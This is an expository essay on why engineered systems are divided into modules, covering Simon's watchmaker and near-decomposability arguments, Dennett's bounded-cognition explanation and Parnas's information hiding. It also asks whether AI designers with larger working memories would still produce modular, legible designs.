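# Why engineered systems are modular, and whether AI designers would keep them so

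## What modules and legibility are, and why designers' limits might explain them

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the system, and modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules. In a table lamp, for example, the pieces inside the bulb depend closely on one another, but the bulb meets the base only at the socket, so anyone can replace a dead bulb without knowing how the bulb or the base works. Most engineered things of any size, from cars to computer programs, have modules. One explanation is that people can think about only a few interacting facts at a time, so they build things in pieces small enough to think about. If that is the whole reason, an AI system that can consider many more facts at once might have little use for modules, and people might be unable to follow its designs.

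### Modules, coupling and interfaces

The definition of a module given above is close to one in *Design Rules* (2000), by the management scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark. Their definition, which *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) still treats as the classic one, makes modularity a matter of degree. In *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (1995), Ulrich adds the requirement that each component of a fully modular product have exactly one function.

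Ulrich compares two cargo trailers that do the same job. In the modular one, a box protects the cargo from the weather, a hitch connects to the car, a bed carries the load, springs suspend the trailer, and wheels transfer the weight to the road. The other trailer has a slotted shell in two halves, and the strips of material between the slots bend and act as springs. The cargo hangs by straps from the springs in the upper half, and the axle is fixed to the spring in the lower half. Because the shell serves as roof, structure and suspension, a designer can't change the suspension without changing the shell.

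Coupling is the extent to which changing one part forces changes in another. If the box of the modular trailer has a slot that fits the edge of the bed exactly, a thicker bed for heavier loads requires a new box. A joint that works with a bed of any thickness removes the dependency. Some coupling always remains. Ulrich remarks that raising a component's operating temperature by 1,000°C would force changes in nearly any neighbouring component. In practice, coupling matters only for changes that somebody might usefully make. A design can therefore be modular with respect to one set of likely changes and tightly coupled with respect to another. The software engineer David Parnas built a theory on this point, using an indexing program as his example.

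An interface is what the designer of one module must know about another module in order to use it. For the trailer's box and bed, that means the dimensions of the surfaces that touch, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint should have to bear. Written specifications often leave out some of what the designer must know. Parnas argued in 1971 that the real connections between modules are the assumptions built into each one about the others, according to *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog post on his paper of that name. He thought it was a dangerous oversimplification to count only the data and control that pass between modules. The lamp's visible interface is its thread and voltage, but the shade's maker also assumed that the bulb would stay fairly cool. A powerful old-fashioned bulb can fit the socket perfectly and still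 scorch the shade.

### Legibility and working memory

Legibility is how well a person can work out from a system's structure what it does and why. Modularity helps because human working memory, the information a designer can hold and relate at one time, is small. An engineer may know thousands of facts about engines but be able to weigh only a handful against each other at once.

A system of 100 parts, in which any part might affect any other, has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to check. Dividing it into ten modules of ten parts each leaves 45 pairs inside each module, or 450 in all, plus 45 pairs of modules. The total is 495, a tenth of what it was. Someone studying a single module has to consider only its own 45 pairs and its nine links to other modules. This reduction depends on the interfaces covering every way the modules affect each other. If they leave out even one, the reader has to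 go back to looking at the whole system.

A module with a complete interface can still be illegible inside. Ulrich's example is the tyre. A driver can replace one knowing little more than its size, yet the tyre's functions are spread across its materials in a way that resists neat division. A trained neural network can be a similar module within a program. Its interface may be as simple as taking in a picture and returning a label, but a reader can learn little from the millions of numbers inside about how it arrives at that label. Modularity lets people use a part without studying its inside, but does not help them much when they need to understand how that part works.

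A system can also be legible without modules. Ulrich notes that makers of disposable ball-point pens merge functions to save material. Such a pen is still easy to understand because it has so few parts.

### Dennett's argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett clearly stated the explanation from designers' limits in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), a paper mainly about whether scientists can study the mind the way engineers study a competitor's product. In his example, Raytheon wants to compete with a General Electric device, so it buys several and takes them apart. Its engineers ask why the wires are so heavy and what the extra memory registers are for, and they assume that such questions have answers. Dennett thought organisms were harder to reverse engineer than artifacts, partly because of how human engineers deal with side effects.

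He observed that two systems that work well separately often interact harmfully when joined, and that an engineer focused on one subsystem cannot foresee those interactions. According to the passage, as Hunt (2001) reproduces it in a student commentary, the only practical defence is to give subsystems single, well-defined functions and "relatively impenetrable boundaries that coincide with the epistemic boundaries of their creators".

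Evolution has no foresight, so unforeseen side effects are no special problem for it. It produces vast numbers of designs whose parts are poorly insulated from one another. Most fail because the parts interfere, and a few survive by luck. Dennett saw an advantage in this wasteful process, because natural selection can keep the rare helpful side effects and ends up with elements that serve several functions. Human engineers block side effects before finding out whether any are useful.

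One explanation for why artifacts are modular, which we can call the bounded-cognition explanation, is that their designers cannot reason about many interactions at once. The mild form of this claim, that designers' limits are one cause among several, is hard to dispute. Langlois (1999), for instance, describes modularity as a very general set of principles for managing complexity. The strong form is that these limits are the whole cause, and only this form implies that modules would disappear if the limits were removed.

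Dennett's passage does not quite establish the strong form, because an engineer can have a narrow view for different reasons. The whole system may be too large for the engineer to hold in mind, the employer may have assigned the other half to someone else, or nobody may know enough to predict how two parts will behave together. A larger working memory would solve the first problem but do little about the other two.

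Dennett himself also qualified the contrast with evolution, pointing out that the kidney is entirely distinct from the heart and that nerves and blood vessels run through the body as separate conduits. Without such separation, people could hardly have reverse-engineered biology at all. Clark (2001), another student commentator, objected that the separation depends on the level at which one looks, since neither organ could survive without the other. That is true, but a lamp's bulb and base also need each other, and modules only require interaction to be weaker between parts than within them. The organs are a difficulty for the strong form because they are modular but had no designer, so something other than a designer's ignorance must be able to produce modules.

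Dennett thought that biological functions also overlap, apparently "all the way down". Models of thinking, for example, usually have a central workspace and a separate long-term memory, but the crude evidence from the brain suggested to him that the same tissue serves as both. A scientist who starts by looking for two components could miss such a design.

### The rival explanations

Limits of thought hardly explain why a table lamp has modules, since anyone can keep the whole lamp in mind. Its bulb is a separate part because bulbs wear out sooner than lamps, and because a factory that makes one standard bulb for many lamps can make it cheaply. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list three general purposes of modular design, of which only the first concerns what a single mind can handle: to make complexity manageable, to let people work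 in parallel, and to accommodate an uncertain future.

The table sets the bounded-cognition explanation beside four rivals. The last column is inference from each explanation taken alone.

| Explanation | Why systems have modules | If the designer's working memory grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded cognition | Designers cannot reason about many interactions at once. | Modules grow larger and their boundaries weaker, until there is little reason to have any. |
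| Reliable assembly | Finished subassemblies survive when work stops or goes wrong, as in Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers. | Modules stay, as long as interruptions and errors do. |
| Changing requirements | People can replace one module when needs change and leave the rest alone. | Modules stay wherever the designer expects change, unless reworking the whole becomes cheap. |
| Divided labour | Several designers can work at once without learning each other's jobs. | Modules stay while designers share the work, and weaken if one designer can do all of it. |
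| Connection cost | Links use up material, space, energy or time, so designs with fewer or shorter links do better. | Little changes, because the product bears the cost whoever designs it. |

Two of the rival explanations overlap with bounded cognition more than the table suggests, and divided labour is one of them. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of a worker who masters circuit assembly while another manages supply chains, neither needing the other's expertise. Work is divided partly because one person could not do everything, so more memory per designer should mean fewer designers and larger modules. But work is also divided to meet deadlines, and more memory would not change that. AI agents working in parallel would still need agreed boundaries, however much each could hold in memory.

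The other reason for modules is that requirements change. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, also by Baldwin and Clark, separates hidden modules, whose design decisions do not affect other modules, from visible ones, which set rules that the designers of other modules must follow. People can freely swap only the hidden ones. A designer with a very large working memory could perhaps trace every consequence of a change through a tangled product, but someone would still have to rebuild and retest the affected parts, which for a trailer means reworking metal. This reason for modules looks weaker in software, where rebuilding costs far less.

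Modularity can also make a product perform worse. If it didn't, even a designer with unlimited memory would have no reason to give it up. Conventional motorcycles have a steel frame separate from the engine and transmission. On several high-performance models, Ulrich reports, the cast aluminium casing of the motor and transmission serves as the frame, which saves weight. Human designers can build this way, but they have to stay in constant contact, and they must test the components together because no component can be judged alone. The motorcycle's designers took on this extra work only where separate parts would have hurt performance most, and left the ignition system modular. If a larger working memory makes coordination easier, designers would probably first remove the boundaries that reduce performance most.

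Physics also limits how modular a system can be. Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that engineers often lack the freedom to choose their modules, and that this freedom seems to depend on the absolute level of power a system needs. Microchip designers have it, but designers of mechanical products often do not, or prefer not to divide their systems so finely. A non-modular machine is therefore weak evidence about its designer's mind.

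### What different kinds of evidence can separate

It is hard to tell the explanations apart by studying ordinary artifacts. Human designers have small working memories, customers who change their minds and colleagues who share the work, so a modular product fits most rows of the table. Even the architect Christopher Alexander's contrast between planned cities and cities that grew over centuries doesn't isolate the effect of the planner's mind, because the cities differ in many other ways. Observers' limits may also skew the evidence. Simon warned in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts might largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would exceed our memory or computing ability. If so, people will tend to find modules in the systems they manage to describe.

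Theorists can isolate a single cause and work out its consequences, but theory alone can't establish how strong that cause is in practice. Simulated evolution gives a cleaner test of some rival explanations because any modules that appear can't be due to a designer's mental limits. Experimenters can introduce changing goals or a penalty for connections and see whether modules evolve. These experiments can show that modularity doesn't require designers' limits, but not how much those limits contribute when people do the designing.

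Circuits and programs produced by automated optimisation are more direct evidence about the bounded-cognition explanation, because the search can produce a design that nobody understands. If these designs are tangled, that gives the explanation some support. But the searches often have one fixed goal and don't divide the work among people, so tangled designs would also fit the explanations based on changing requirements and divided labour.

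AI coding agents are the closest thing available to a non-human designer. Experimenters can test whether modules are useful to such a designer by giving the same agent clean or tangled code and comparing how well it works. The code that agents write on their own is harder to interpret. Agents learned from programs that people wrote, so an agent that divides its code into modules may need them or may just be imitating those programs.

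## Simon's theory: stable parts and weak links between them

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed a theory of modules that mostly doesn't rely on the designer's mental limits. The theory is about hierarchies. Simon used the word for any system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to some lowest level, whether or not any part controls another. A book is a hierarchy in this sense because it is divided into chapters, sections and paragraphs, each within the one before.

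In *The Architect of Complexity*, Levin praises Simon's 1962 paper for interweaving complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. But the interweaving makes it easy to miss that some of Simon's arguments are about how a system gets built and others are about how it behaves once it exists. One kind of argument can apply to a system when the other doesn't.

### The watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers phone often. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone, so he has to start again. Hora's watches are just as complicated, but he first makes subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves. Ten of these make a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When the phone rings, Hora loses only the subassembly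 he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

Hora must complete 100 small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the watch itself, which makes 111 assemblies of ten steps each. To compare the two men, we need the average number of steps to complete an assembly of k parts when the phone has a chance p of ringing during each step. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for an MIT course on computer systems, derives this average as follows.

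Adding one part succeeds with probability 1 − p, so on average it takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries. Before each try the watchmaker must have the previous k − 1 parts in place, because a failed try destroys them. If S(k) is the average number of steps for k parts, then

S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0.

Writing this out for each smaller assembly in turn gives S(k) = T + T² + … + Tᵏ. That is a geometric series, and its sum simplifies to

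S(k) = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p.

The same formula gives the average number of tosses before a biased coin shows k heads in a row. Tempus needs the equivalent of 1,000 heads in a row, and runs that long are very hard to get.

Simon chose p = 0.01, or on average one interruption in every hundred steps. Tempus then needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each subassembly, or 1,174 for all 111, so Tempus needs about 1,970 times as many steps. Working continuously at one minute a step, Hora would finish a watch in under twenty hours and Tempus in more than four years.

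Simon's published figure of 4,000 is wrong. He multiplied three ratios: 1/111, because Hora has more assemblies to complete; 20, because Tempus loses about 100 parts per interruption and Hora about five; and 20,000, because Tempus needs that many times more attempts for each assembly he completes. Saltzer credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error, which he traces to the 20. The 20 is the ratio of work lost per interruption, but nine out of ten of Hora's attempts finish without one. Hora's average attempt, including those, takes about 9.6 steps, while Tempus's takes about 100, or 10.5 times as many. Replacing 20 with 10.5 gives roughly the correct figure.

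An error of a factor of two hardly matters to the parable, but the choice of p, the probability of an interruption at each step, matters far more. Simon and Saltzer worked out only the case of one interruption in a hundred steps. The table applies Saltzer's formula to lower rates and adds a watchmaker that neither of them considered, who builds ten subassemblies of 100 parts each and then joins them.

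| Chance of interruption per step | Tempus: one assembly of 1,000 parts | Ten subassemblies of 100 parts | Hora: 111 assemblies of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,743 | 1,174 |
| 0.005 | 29,857 | 1,312 | 1,141 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,062 | 1,116 |
| 0.0002 | 1,107 | 1,020 | 1,111 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,110 |

Halving the chance of interruption at each step from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts Hora's advantage from nearly two thousandfold to 26-fold. At 0.001 he is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. If the phone never rings, Hora is slower, taking 1,110 minutes to Tempus's 1,000, because he has 110 subassemblies to fit together that Tempus does not have. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives the same figures. The two men are equally fast at one interruption in about 4,800 steps, or one phone call in eighty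 hours of work at a minute a step.

The advantage of modules therefore comes from how often work is lost, and modules themselves add a little work. The middle column shows that the best module size also depends on the interruptions. Subassemblies of ten do better than subassemblies of 100 when calls are frequent, but worse when calls are rare. A more reliable builder should therefore use bigger modules, and only an extremely reliable one should do without them.

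Tempus could also have used a simpler remedy, a clamp that holds an unfinished watch together while he is on the phone. An interruption would then lose him only one step, so at p = 0.01 he would need about 1,000 / 0.99 = 1,010 steps, fewer than Hora. His watch would be no more modular than before. He needed a way to keep partial work, and subassemblies are only one way to do that. Simon came close to this point when he discussed nylon, whose molecules are long chains of identical units. A chain is stable at any length, so it can grow one unit at a time without forming subassemblies first. He classed it as a limiting case of hierarchy, but we could equally compare it to Tempus's clamped watch, which also keeps partial work at every step.

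If we take interruptions literally, this weakens the parable considerably for software, where saving unfinished work takes almost no effort. It weakens the parable less if we count errors as interruptions. Suppose part 400 is faulty and nobody can tell until the watch is complete. The clamp only preserves the fault, and Tempus has to take the watch apart to find it. Hora may be able to check each subassembly as he finishes it.

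Saltzer noticed another limit. Stable subassemblies matter for things that people or nature assemble repeatedly, such as organisms, but the internet's naming system is hierarchical even though it was put together only once or twice. In the name ginger.lcs.mit.edu, a central authority created "edu" and delegated the names inside it to somebody else, who created "mit" and delegated the next level in the same way. Eventually, a person in one building could choose "ginger" and be confident that it was unique. No single office could have named the internet's 450 million computers (the figure in Saltzer's notes). The hierarchy exists to delegate this work, which is a way of dividing labour and would be needed even if nobody ever lost any work.

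### The clicking safe

Simon's watchmakers already know how to build a watch, but designers usually have to find out what to build, and Simon illustrated that problem with a safe. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly should expect to go through about half, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial then takes about 50 tries, and the whole safe about 500.

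The clicks help so much because the correct setting of each dial does not depend on the others. If the dials instead worked in pairs, and a pair clicked only when both of its dials were right, each pair would have 10,000 combinations and take about 5,000 tries. The five pairs would take about 25,000 tries, which is fifty times as many as with separate dials but still far fewer than the silent safe requires. Coupling between parts slows any search by trial and error in this way. Designers of the motorcycle whose engine casing also serves as its frame face the same problem, since they have to test the components together.

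In Simon's account, a click plays the same role for a problem solver as a stable subassembly does for a watchmaker, because both show that a partial result is worth keeping. He thought that human problem solving, from the clumsiest to the most insightful, was just trial and error combined with rules of thumb about what to try first. He also warned that the watchmaker parable gives a very conservative estimate of what hierarchy saves, because the parts always come together in the right order, whereas the safe example may exaggerate the saving, because it treats every arrangement as equally likely to be right.

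A better memory would not lower either figure for the safe. The fifty billion billion already assumes that the burglar never tries the same combination twice. Understanding the lock well enough to work out the combination would help. The argument therefore applies to any designer that has to find out by trial whether a design works, however large its memory, and it weakens as prediction replaces trial.

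### Rooms and cubicles

Near-decomposability describes how a system behaves once it exists. A system is decomposable if its subsystems do not affect one another at all, and nearly decomposable if they do so only weakly. Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles and let heat pass easily. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

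Simon's model is a table, or matrix, of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. His version has three cubicles in room A, two in room B and three in room C. The table below gives his rate for every pair that shares a wall. The rate for all other pairs is zero.

| Rooms | Cubicles that share a wall | Rate of heat flow |
|---|---|---|
| Within A | A1 and A2; A2 and A3 | 100 |
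| Within B | B1 and B2 | 100 |
| Within C | C1 and C2; C2 and C3 | 100 |
| Between A and B | A1 and B1; A3 and B2 | 2 |
| Between A and B | A2 and B1; A2 and B2 | 1 |
| Between B and C | B1 and C1; B2 and C3 | 2 |
| Between B and C | B1 and C2; B2 and C2 | 1 |

The matrix has a row and a column for every cubicle. If cubicles in the same room are listed next to one another, all the large numbers lie in three square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. No entry outside the blocks is larger than 2. A matrix is nearly decomposable if some ordering of its rows and columns produces this pattern, with every entry outside the blocks below some small number ε. How small ε has to be depends on how good an approximation one wants.

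Simon and the economist Albert Ando had worked out two consequences of this in a 1961 paper. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through their aggregate behaviour. In the building, each room settles to its own average temperature almost as if the other rooms were not there, and from then on only that average affects its neighbours. With the numbers in the table and cubicles of equal size, temperature differences inside a room die away roughly fifty times as fast as the difference between rooms A and C. Once the rooms have settled, three thermometers, one in each room, are enough instead of eight.

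The average temperature works much like an interface. Predicting what happens next door requires knowing only room B's average temperature, not how its cubicles are arranged. Similarly, an engineer working on a nearly decomposable product can study one part for a while and treat the rest as a few fixed quantities. This simplifies the work for any designer, but a designer with a small working memory needs the simplification more.

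Simon pointed out that this pattern needs an explanation because systems in nature often have it, although very few conceivable matrices do. One of his explanations comes from chemistry. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom combine into water, they use theirs up, and the molecule then interacts with its surroundings through much weaker forces. A typical covalent bond, the kind inside the molecule, has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds between molecules. Strong links form first, and weak ones then join the resulting units into something larger. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) still attributes the pattern to this order of assembly, from the strongest interactions to the weakest.

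Simon thought that organisations have departments for a similar reason. A person can carry on only one conversation at a time and cannot be a friend to large numbers of people, so each person can have only a limited number of strong ties, just as an atom can form only a limited number of chemical bonds. This part of the theory does depend on limited minds, but those of the organisation's members rather than its designer. If the members could hold fifty conversations at once, they would presumably need fewer departments.

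Stable parts can still be strongly linked. Hora's subassemblies stay together on the bench, but the parable does not cover how they interact in a finished watch. In a working mechanical watch they interact strongly, since the spring drives the wheels and stopping one wheel stops the rest. A watch can therefore be modular to assemble and tightly coupled when it runs, so the parable does not by itself explain why the parts of a product would work independently.

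Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that weak links stay weak. Heat flow is linear, so half the temperature difference moves half the heat. In a chaotic system, however, a tiny initial difference can grow into a large one. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on the 1996 edition of Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, argues that this makes it doubtful whether anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems, and calls the 1962 view "decidedly pre-chaos". Simon added a favourable discussion of chaos in 1996 but did not change his position on near-decomposability. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the 1962 paper, similarly objects that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy. The effects of these connections are nonlinear and hard to predict, and he calls it "a little optimistic" to suppose that they matter less than the rest.

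The objection is a good one for storms and street protests, and a fire alarm shows that it can also apply to buildings. The wire between two rooms carries almost no energy, yet a signal along it empties the second room. Even if the matrix recorded effects instead of energy, no single number would describe this link, because it has a strong effect when the alarm sounds and none on most days.

A better reply for engineered systems is that designers can often keep a weak link weak. A fuse, for example, cuts off a surge before it reaches the next circuit. Engineers then have to put effort and resources into near-decomposability, and Simon's theory describes what they gain from it. Cilliers did not reject hierarchy, and he thought that complexity researchers could have saved themselves a lot of trouble by taking Simon seriously.

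Another difficulty is that a part may belong to more than one whole. *Complex systems* (2011), from the same blog, gives the example of a business lobby that influences both a government's policy and a healthcare company's strategy but is not a subsystem of either. Simon had met a similar case in economics. Most prices depend closely on only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly every industry, so he had to loosen his definition slightly to include them. Many machines have a similar part, such as a power supply that feeds all the others.

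### What has time to evolve, and what people can see

Simon gave two explanations for why hierarchies seem to be everywhere. The first is that, among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve. The second is that observers may largely miss any complex systems that lack a hierarchy.

Simon extended the watchmaker parable to evolution in nature. Parts drift together at random and drift apart again unless they reach a stable arrangement. Since many groups can form at the same time, he estimated that the time a complex system needs to evolve grows with its number of levels, not its number of parts. If each group combines ten parts or smaller groups, going from a thousand parts to a million only raises the number of levels from three to six. Simon did not take the numbers seriously and said his assumptions were unrealistic, but he believed they understated the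 advantage of hierarchy.

Forty years later, Simon (2002) made an argument that does not depend on unfinished assemblies falling apart. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* proposed that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster under ordinary mutation and selection. If how well one organ works does not depend on the details of the others, selection can improve each organ separately, much as the burglar sets one dial at a time. This is a stronger reason than the watchmaker parable to expect modules without a designer, because the advantage remains even if a clamp holds unfinished assemblies together.

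However, an abstract in the 2001 conference programme of ISHPSSB, a society for the history, philosophy and social study of biology, describes simulations in which selection linked elements that had seemed unrelated, until their interactions spanned the whole organism. The presenters concluded that intuitions like Simon's may mislead. Both results could hold, since a modular organism might improve faster while selection also keeps creating new links inside it. Simulated evolution has since become the main way to find out which tendency is stronger, and under what conditions.

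Artifacts also evolve in a loose sense, as people copy and extend the ones that work. Saltzer reads the 1962 paper as a claim that as systems grow more complex, only the hierarchical ones survive. This claim doesn't require systems to begin with a hierarchy, and his notes mention several that did not. Early file systems were flat lists, and so were the names of computers on networks. MS-DOS, Microsoft's early operating system, had hardly any hierarchy, and the World Wide Web had none. Structure came later, for instance when the Multics operating system put files inside folders. This fits Simon's theory, but it fits the bounded-cognition explanation equally well, since people can easily remember a flat list only while it is short.

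The notes also list objections to hierarchy that Saltzer could not find in Simon's paper. A hierarchical design may take more components, rule out a function that someone needs, or be hard to adapt to new circumstances. The right hierarchy can also be very hard to find among thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible.

The conclusion about observers describes a selection effect, in which the world may look hierarchical because the parts of it that aren't hierarchical elude us. Simon left open whether this is the explanation or whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical. He thought that his argument from evolution made the second explanation "at least half the truth".

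Observers can also impose a hierarchy where there isn't much of one. Simon noted that people draw a face by outlining the head, then adding eyes and a mouth, and then pupils and lashes. They seem to remember the face as a kind of topical outline. Such an outline has no place for relations between details of different features, so untrained people tend to lose those relations. Saltzer suspects that meteorologists similarly model the weather as a hierarchy because that makes the calculation manageable, not because the weather is really built that way.

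Even where a hierarchy is real, it may not be the only one. *A Critical Evaluation of the Concept of Hierarchy*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that people can conceive of the same system in several ways, some hierarchical and some not. Saltzer's example is a book, which a reader divides into chapters and paragraphs and a printer divides into pages and lines. Both divisions are correct, and which one counts as the book's structure depends on whether someone wants to follow the argument or replace a torn page.

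Philip Agre, a professor at UCLA, suspected that Simon's own viewpoint had shaped what he saw. According to Foss (2006), in *Simon on Hierarchy*, Agre traced the 1962 paper to a quarrel with general systems theory, a movement that ranked self-organisation above hierarchy, and thought the paper reflected an era when people had great faith in large, centrally managed organisations. Joe Mahoney gave the best reply in a comment under Foss's post. He pointed out that Simon used "hierarchy" to mean only that systems contain subsystems, and did not say whether authority or a market should coordinate them. The theory therefore does not favour bosses. Agre may still be right about the history, since people surrounded by big corporations may well notice nested structures more readily. But the origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true, and the calculations for the watchmakers and the safe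 do not depend on when Simon wrote.

The selection effect works differently for artifacts than for nature. A tangled natural system still exists if naturalists overlook it, but an engineer who cannot follow a tangled design will probably never build it. Simon's warning, applied to designers instead of observers, is nearly the same as Dennett's argument that engineers draw boundaries where their own knowledge ends. This version could explain why artifacts themselves are modular, and not only the ones that people notice.

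Artifacts at least make the observer's bias easier to check. Nobody has a complete list of the interactions in a rainforest, but all of a program's source code can be examined, and a simple tool can record which files refer to which others. The links can then be counted even if the program is too tangled for anyone to understand. But someone has to decide what counts as a link, and a tool that records only references will miss the shared assumptions that worried Parnas, such as two files that both expect two-digit years.

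## Parnas's theory: hiding decisions that are likely to change

If two files both assume two-digit years, a programmer has to change both when the program must handle four-digit years. Parnas proposed keeping each such assumption inside one module, so that the programmers of other modules never need to know it. He called this rule information hiding, meaning that each module should hide one design decision from the others. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) argued for the rule by designing the same small program twice.

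Modular programming was already popular by then. An earlier version of the paper, from 1971, begins with the joke that if programmers sang hymns, many would praise modular programming. But the large systems most often cited as problems were highly modular. Parnas thought the usual advice to divide a system into modules was incomplete without guidance on where to divide it.

### One program, two designs

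Parnas's program produces a keyword-in-context index, which libraries relied on before computers could search full texts. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes every circular shift of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Old Clock Repair" also gives "Clock Repair Old" and "Repair Old Clock". It then prints all the shifts in one alphabetical list, so a reader can find "Old Clock Repair" under C, O or R. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but Parnas asked his readers to treat it as if it were a large project.

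Parnas believed, based on some small experiments, that most programmers would draw a flowchart and make each major step a module. The input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (a fixed-size unit of memory). The circular shift module makes a table that gives each shift's starting address and the number of its original line. The alphabetizing module makes a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order, and the output module uses that table to print the index. A master control module runs the other four in turn.

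This design has clear interfaces, but they consist of the tables and the stored lines themselves. Whoever writes the output module has to know that the characters are stored in groups of four, which special character marks the end of a word, and what the entries in both tables mean.

Parnas's information-hiding design adds a line storage module, and the other modules can reach the lines only through its functions. For example, CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r. A programmer who uses this function can't tell whether the characters are packed, or even whether the lines are in memory. The circular shifter has similar functions and behaves like a longer list that contains every shift. It may store the shifts or work out each character on request. The alphabetizer has a function ITH(i) that returns the number of the shift in position i of the alphabetical order. Input, output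 and master control remain, but the modules no longer match the processing steps, because almost everything the program does involves line storage.

Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody might well want to change. The table shows which modules would need revision.

| Change | Flowchart design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
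| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | All five modules | Line storage |
| Pack the characters differently, or not at all | All five modules | Line storage |
| Store the shifts in full, or compute them on request, instead of keeping a table of addresses | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Sort the shifts gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

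Going by Parnas's analysis, the five changes require 16 revisions of modules in the flowchart design and five in the other. (He may have counted slightly too many, because master control would need to change only if it also allocates memory.)

However, Parnas chose both the changes and the modules, so we should expect them to match. Suppose a library wants to print a shelf number beside each title. In the flowchart design, the input module can store the numbers in a new table, and the output module can look them up because it already has the line number for each shift. In the information-hiding design, the output module can access only the shifts, so the programmers would also have to add functions to line storage and the circular shifter, revising four modules instead of two. Information hiding protects against the changes a designer expects, but it can make other changes harder.

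Parnas also found what he called a design error in his own design. He had specified the order in which the circular shifter numbers its shifts, although no other module needed a particular order. This ruled out a version in which the shifter produces the shifts in alphabetical order and the alphabetizer has nothing to do.

Information hiding also differs from the hierarchy in Simon's theory. Parnas used "hierarchy" for an arrangement in which modules depend on one another in one direction only. The circular shifter, for example, depends on line storage, which works without it. This lets programmers remove the upper levels and build something else on the lower ones. But a program arranged this way could still expose every important decision in its interfaces. Parnas concluded that hierarchy and clean division were both desirable but independent of each other.

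### Which benefits depend on a small memory

Parnas lists three benefits that people expected from modular programming. Separate groups could work in parallel with little communication, and programmers could change one module drastically without changing the others. The third benefit, and the only one directly about understanding, was that readers could study the system one module at a time.

A designer with unlimited working memory could most easily do without that benefit. To understand the output module of the flowchart design, a reader has to know something about input, circular shift and alphabetizing, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas thought that people could understand this design only as a whole and that the other design was better, though he called this judgement subjective. A designer with unlimited memory would still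 need time to read the whole program but could then relate any detail to any other. A person checking that designer's work would still find the program as hard to understand as before.

Information hiding also helps parallel development, because groups can start separate work much earlier. In the flowchart design, the groups have to work out the table formats together, and carefully, because the efficiency of every module depends on them. In the information-hiding design, they only have to agree on the names of the functions and the number and types of their parameters. Designers with better memories would still have this benefit as long as they shared the work, because memory doesn't help with a format that somebody else hasn't chosen yet.

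Flexibility is the hardest case. A designer with unlimited memory could revise all five modules of the flowchart design without missing a dependency, and in software the extra testing may take little effort. But a designer doesn't always control everything that depends on a decision. Baldwin recounts in a retrospective on *Design Rules* that IBM gave the processors in its System/360 family of computers a common interface to software, so that customers could upgrade their machines without rewriting their programs. IBM's engineers could not have rewritten those programs themselves, however well they remembered their own design.

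### Boundaries that disappear when the program is assembled

Parnas pointed out that his two designs could produce identical running programs. In the flowchart design, the programmer of the output module writes the instructions that find the right machine word and extract one of its four characters. In the information-hiding design, that programmer writes a call to a function, and the line storage module contains the instructions for extracting the character. If a tool replaces each call with those instructions, the two designs can result in the same code.

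A program's runnable representation is the form that the machine executes, and Parnas thought it only needed to be good for running. People use other representations to change, document and understand the program, and the two designs still differ in those. This is easier to accept because Parnas used "module" to mean a responsibility that somebody takes on, not necessarily a section of the finished code.

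Parnas had a practical reason for separating the two. An index of 1,000 titles, each with eight words and 50 characters, would have 8,000 shifts, or 400,000 characters to print. If printing each character takes a call to the circular shifter, which then calls line storage, printing alone would take 800,000 calls. In the flowchart design, control passes between modules only occasionally. Parnas warned that such frequent calls could make the information-hiding design much less efficient if it were programmed carelessly.

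Parnas therefore proposed a tool that would let programmers write as if every function were a separate routine and would then insert the function's instructions directly wherever that was faster. Modern compilers do much the same. He accepted that the boundaries between modules might no longer be clear in the final code, so the computer would also have to keep the versions of the program that people work on, along with a program that translates between them and the runnable version.

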